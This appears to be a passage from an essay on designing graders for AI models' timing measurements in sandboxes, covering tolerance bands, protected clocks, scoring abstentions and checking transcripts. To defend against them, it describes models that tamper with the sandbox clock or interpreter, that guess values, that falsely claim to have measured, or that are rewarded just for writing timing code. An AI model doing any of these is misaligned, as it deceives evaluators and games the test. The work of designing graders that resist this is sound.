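where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, n is the number of runs and k is about 2.1 for 20 runs. With s = 0.06 the band is 1.14x, and a guess over a factor of 100 hits it 5.6% of the time. With s = 0.2 it is 1.54x, the guess succeeds 19% of the time, and the penalty has to exceed 0.23 points. The evaluator should fix the largest acceptable guessing rate in advance and drop the items that exceed it, instead of accepting whatever band the noise demands.

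The grader has to use the same summary statistic that the question asks for. If the model reports its fastest run and the grader uses the average, the two can differ by more than the tolerance band on a busy machine. For the same reason, Molakalapalli and colleagues define exactly which part of each job their timer covers. Most of their custom training scripts stop the timer without waiting for the GPU to finish, so a correct answer about how long the GPU's work took would differ from the recorded time.

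The grader also needs a clock that the model's code can't alter. In many microVMs the model has root access and can set the calendar clock. In any sandbox where the model can write files, it may install a library that replaces the time functions, or change the Python installation, perhaps while solving some other problem. Timing the run from outside removes this risk, but the measurement then includes the time taken to start the program and communicate with the sandbox.

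The grader can subtract that time by timing a second script that does everything except the sort. If the full script takes 0.71 seconds from outside and the reduced one takes 0.31, the sort takes 0.40. If each figure varies by 10 milliseconds, the difference varies by 14, or 3.5% of the sort time. If a function takes only microseconds, the script has to repeat it many times to make the difference measurable from outside.

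Timing from outside the sandbox protects only the clock. If the model's code has changed the program or the interpreter, the grader gets an accurate time for the changed version. Running the reference in a fresh copy of the sandbox avoids this, but the copy may start on different hardware, so a fresh copy on the same host is better where the operator can arrange it.

### The objection that the grader times a different run

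A critic could argue that the grader never measures what the model measured. The two runs happen at different times, and the grader's run may change the conditions by filling caches, using up the CPU quota and warming the processor. If the runs overlap, they also compete for resources.

The grader can avoid most of these effects by leaving at least one quota period between runs, never running at the same time as the model, and using a warm-up run to put both measurements in the same state. If the question is about the first run after a restore, the grader needs a newly restored copy instead of a warm-up run.

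The remaining difference is the variation between separate runs, which depends heavily on the environment. In PreRun's repeated measurements on a graphics processor, the median variation was 0.27% within one launch of the program and 3.2% between launches, though a few jobs varied by up to 20%. A reference from a separate launch on that processor would almost always be within a factor of 1.25 of an honest answer. On the busy machines where Chambon and colleagues first ran their programs, unchanged code could score very differently from one run to the next. The objection therefore matters little on quiet, isolated processors but is nearly decisive on a crowded machine.

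The software that passes the model's commands to the sandbox can record when each command starts and ends. This record is most useful when the question concerns one particular event, such as "How long did your last command take?", because a second run can't answer that. It gives the grader a reference time for the actual event, though that time includes some overhead.

Graders can also use these timestamps to rule out some other answers. If a model's answer for a sort time is 12 seconds but no command in its session lasted longer than 3 seconds, the answer can't be a direct measurement unless the sandbox's clock runs at a different rate or the program continued in the background.

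### When "cannot be measured here" is the right answer

Abstaining is right if no method available in the sandbox would produce an answer inside the band often enough to justify risking the penalty. Clear cases are the duration of a loop that does no input or output while the clock is frozen, and a cycle count in a browser.

The model must also be able to discover the obstacle. It can detect a frozen clock by timing a long loop and getting zero, but a clock that is three hours slow after a snapshot may look normal. If the model reports the slow clock's reading, it makes a mistake it could not have avoided, since it had no particular reason to abstain. The evaluator should correct the clock, provide some way to check it, or remove the question.

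*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a similarly structured evaluation by Yin and colleagues. For some questions the model has no suitable tool, and for others it has only a distracting one. Yin and colleagues found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning made them more likely to use tools that did not exist or did not fit the task. A sandbox without a clock resembles the missing tool, and one with a frozen clock resembles the distracting tool. The frozen clock is the harder test because a careless model can copy a precise-looking 0.000 from the program's output.

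A probe run establishes beforehand which answer to expect. In the sandbox that the model will use, the evaluator's script should

- find the smallest step of each clock,
- time a fixed computation and one ten times as long, to see whether the clock follows the work,
- sleep for ten seconds while the evaluator times the sleep from outside,
- try to read the performance counters and any clock that the host provides, and
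- measure the quantity in question 20 times by the best known method.

If all 20 results fall inside the band, the method's true success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the grader can expect a value. If none do, the rate is at most 14%, and the grader can expect an abstention. Items with mixed results need a wider band, a longer program or a quieter machine.

A failed probe proves only that the methods in the script don't work. A model might find another method that does, such as making a network request to advance a frozen clock. So the grader should accept a value inside the band, even on an item marked unmeasurable, if the transcript shows how the model obtained it.

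Under Kalai and colleagues' proposed rule, an abstention earns the same score on every question, so a model that abstains because it found a frozen clock scores no better than one that abstains without checking. With a probe run, the evaluator can instead award a full point for abstaining on unmeasurable items and nothing for abstaining on the others. Suppose a fifth of the items are unmeasurable and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. A model that always abstains averages 0.2 points. A model that measures where it can, with the 10% noise and narrow band used earlier, and abstains elsewhere averages 0.82.

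Each unmeasurable item should be paired with one that asks the same question in a sandbox with a working clock. A model that tests its clock should abstain on the unmeasurable item and answer the other. A high abstention rate on the unmeasurable items alone would be weak evidence that a model does this, because Moon found that merely naming the abstention reply made small models abstain on most questions. Ravikumar recommends reporting correct, wrong and abstained answers separately, and the evaluator should do so for each group of items.

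The reply also needs a fixed form, such as "cannot be measured here" followed by a reason. In Moon's main test, graders who relied on the first sentence of each reply would have missed many abstentions. The reason lets the grader tell a finding ("the clock did not advance during a three-second loop") from an excuse, such as citing the lack of a network connection when the question is only about timing a sort. Ravikumar separates abstention due to uncertainty from refusal on policy grounds, so a reply saying that the model isn't allowed to run code belongs in its own category.

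### Measured values with an uncertainty

An answer like "0.41 seconds, probably between 0.38 and 0.44" falls between a plain value and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes are deliberately simple and that it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to expressions of uncertainty. Ravikumar's proposal also leaves the question of partial answers open.

Timing answers can be scored exactly because they are numbers. The grader can ask the model for a range that has a 90% probability of containing the reference, then apply the interval score, a standard rule for judging forecasts. The score is calculated on a logarithmic scale as the width of the range plus, if the reference falls outside it, 20 times the distance from the reference to the nearest end. Lower scores are better.

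| Reported range | Width | Extra for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 0.44 s | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 to 10 s | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 0.30 to 0.32 s | 0.06 | 4.96 | 5.02 |

A model minimizes its expected score by choosing a range that the reference falls below 5% of the time and above 5% of the time. A very wide range therefore scores poorly, and a narrow one is penalized if it misses. Evaluators no longer have to choose one band for every sandbox, because a model that reports its uncertainty honestly should give a wider range when there is more noise. Comparing scores across sandboxes is still unfair, since even a perfect range is wider on a noisy machine.

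A bound can also be a correct answer. If a clock has 4-millisecond steps and the program can run only once, a reading of zero supports no answer more precise than "less than 4 milliseconds". The grader should accept that answer if the reference value is below the bound and the probe run revealed no way to measure the time more precisely.

Graders should not give credit for an uncertainty estimate that has no basis. Ten runs that agree to within 1% justify a narrow range for another run in the same conditions, but not for the true duration if the model never checked the clock's rate. Mentioning such an unchecked assumption helps the reader, although the interval score does not measure it.

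### Checking the number or checking the transcript

A grader can compare the reported number with the reference, or read the transcript (the record of the model's messages, commands and their output) to see whether the model took a measurement. Comparing the numbers is easy and leaves little room for interpretation, but a correct guess would also pass.

A wider band accepts more guesses. Suppose 30% of the answers are guesses and the rest are honest measurements with 10% noise. With the 1.25x band, 4.5% of the accepted answers are guesses, and the 2x band raises that to 11%. If the guesses come from a model that predicts as well as Claude did on PreRun's 16 generation jobs, all of them fall within the 2x band and make up the full 30% of accepted answers.

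Software can do much of the transcript check. It can confirm that the model ran the program, that the code read a suitable clock before and after the timed work, and that the reported number appears in the output or follows from it. It can also compare that number with the command's recorded start and end times. A model that writes "I measured 0.41 seconds" without having run anything is making a false claim even if the number is right, and a grader can detect this only from the transcript.

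A transcript can show that the model took a measurement even when its answer is wrong. The model may have included the interpreter's startup time, timed an already sorted list, or printed one number and reported another. Programs can also time themselves in ways that a search for `perf_counter` misses. A language model can read the transcript more flexibly, but it also makes mistakes. In Moon's study, the main automatic grader agreed with adjudicated labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, and a rule-based grader agreed on 83.8%. Those replies were short factual answers, and judging whether code measures the right thing is probably harder.

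The two checks are most useful together, because each resolves cases that the other can't:

- **Right number, real measurement.** The answer earns full credit.
- **Right number, no measurement.** The answer earns nothing if the question asked for a measurement. If it asked only for the duration, the grader has to accept it, and the evaluator should make the next version harder to guess.
- **Wrong number, sound measurement.** The grader should repeat the reference before imposing the penalty. If many models fall outside the band on the same side, the reference or the question is probably at fault.
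- **Wrong number, no measurement.** The answer earns the full penalty, and the evaluator should record separately whether the model claimed to have measured.

If the score is also used for training, rewarding a model just for including timing code could teach it to include the code without using the result. Most of the reward should then depend on the reported number, and the transcript check should only withhold credit from answers that no measurement supports.
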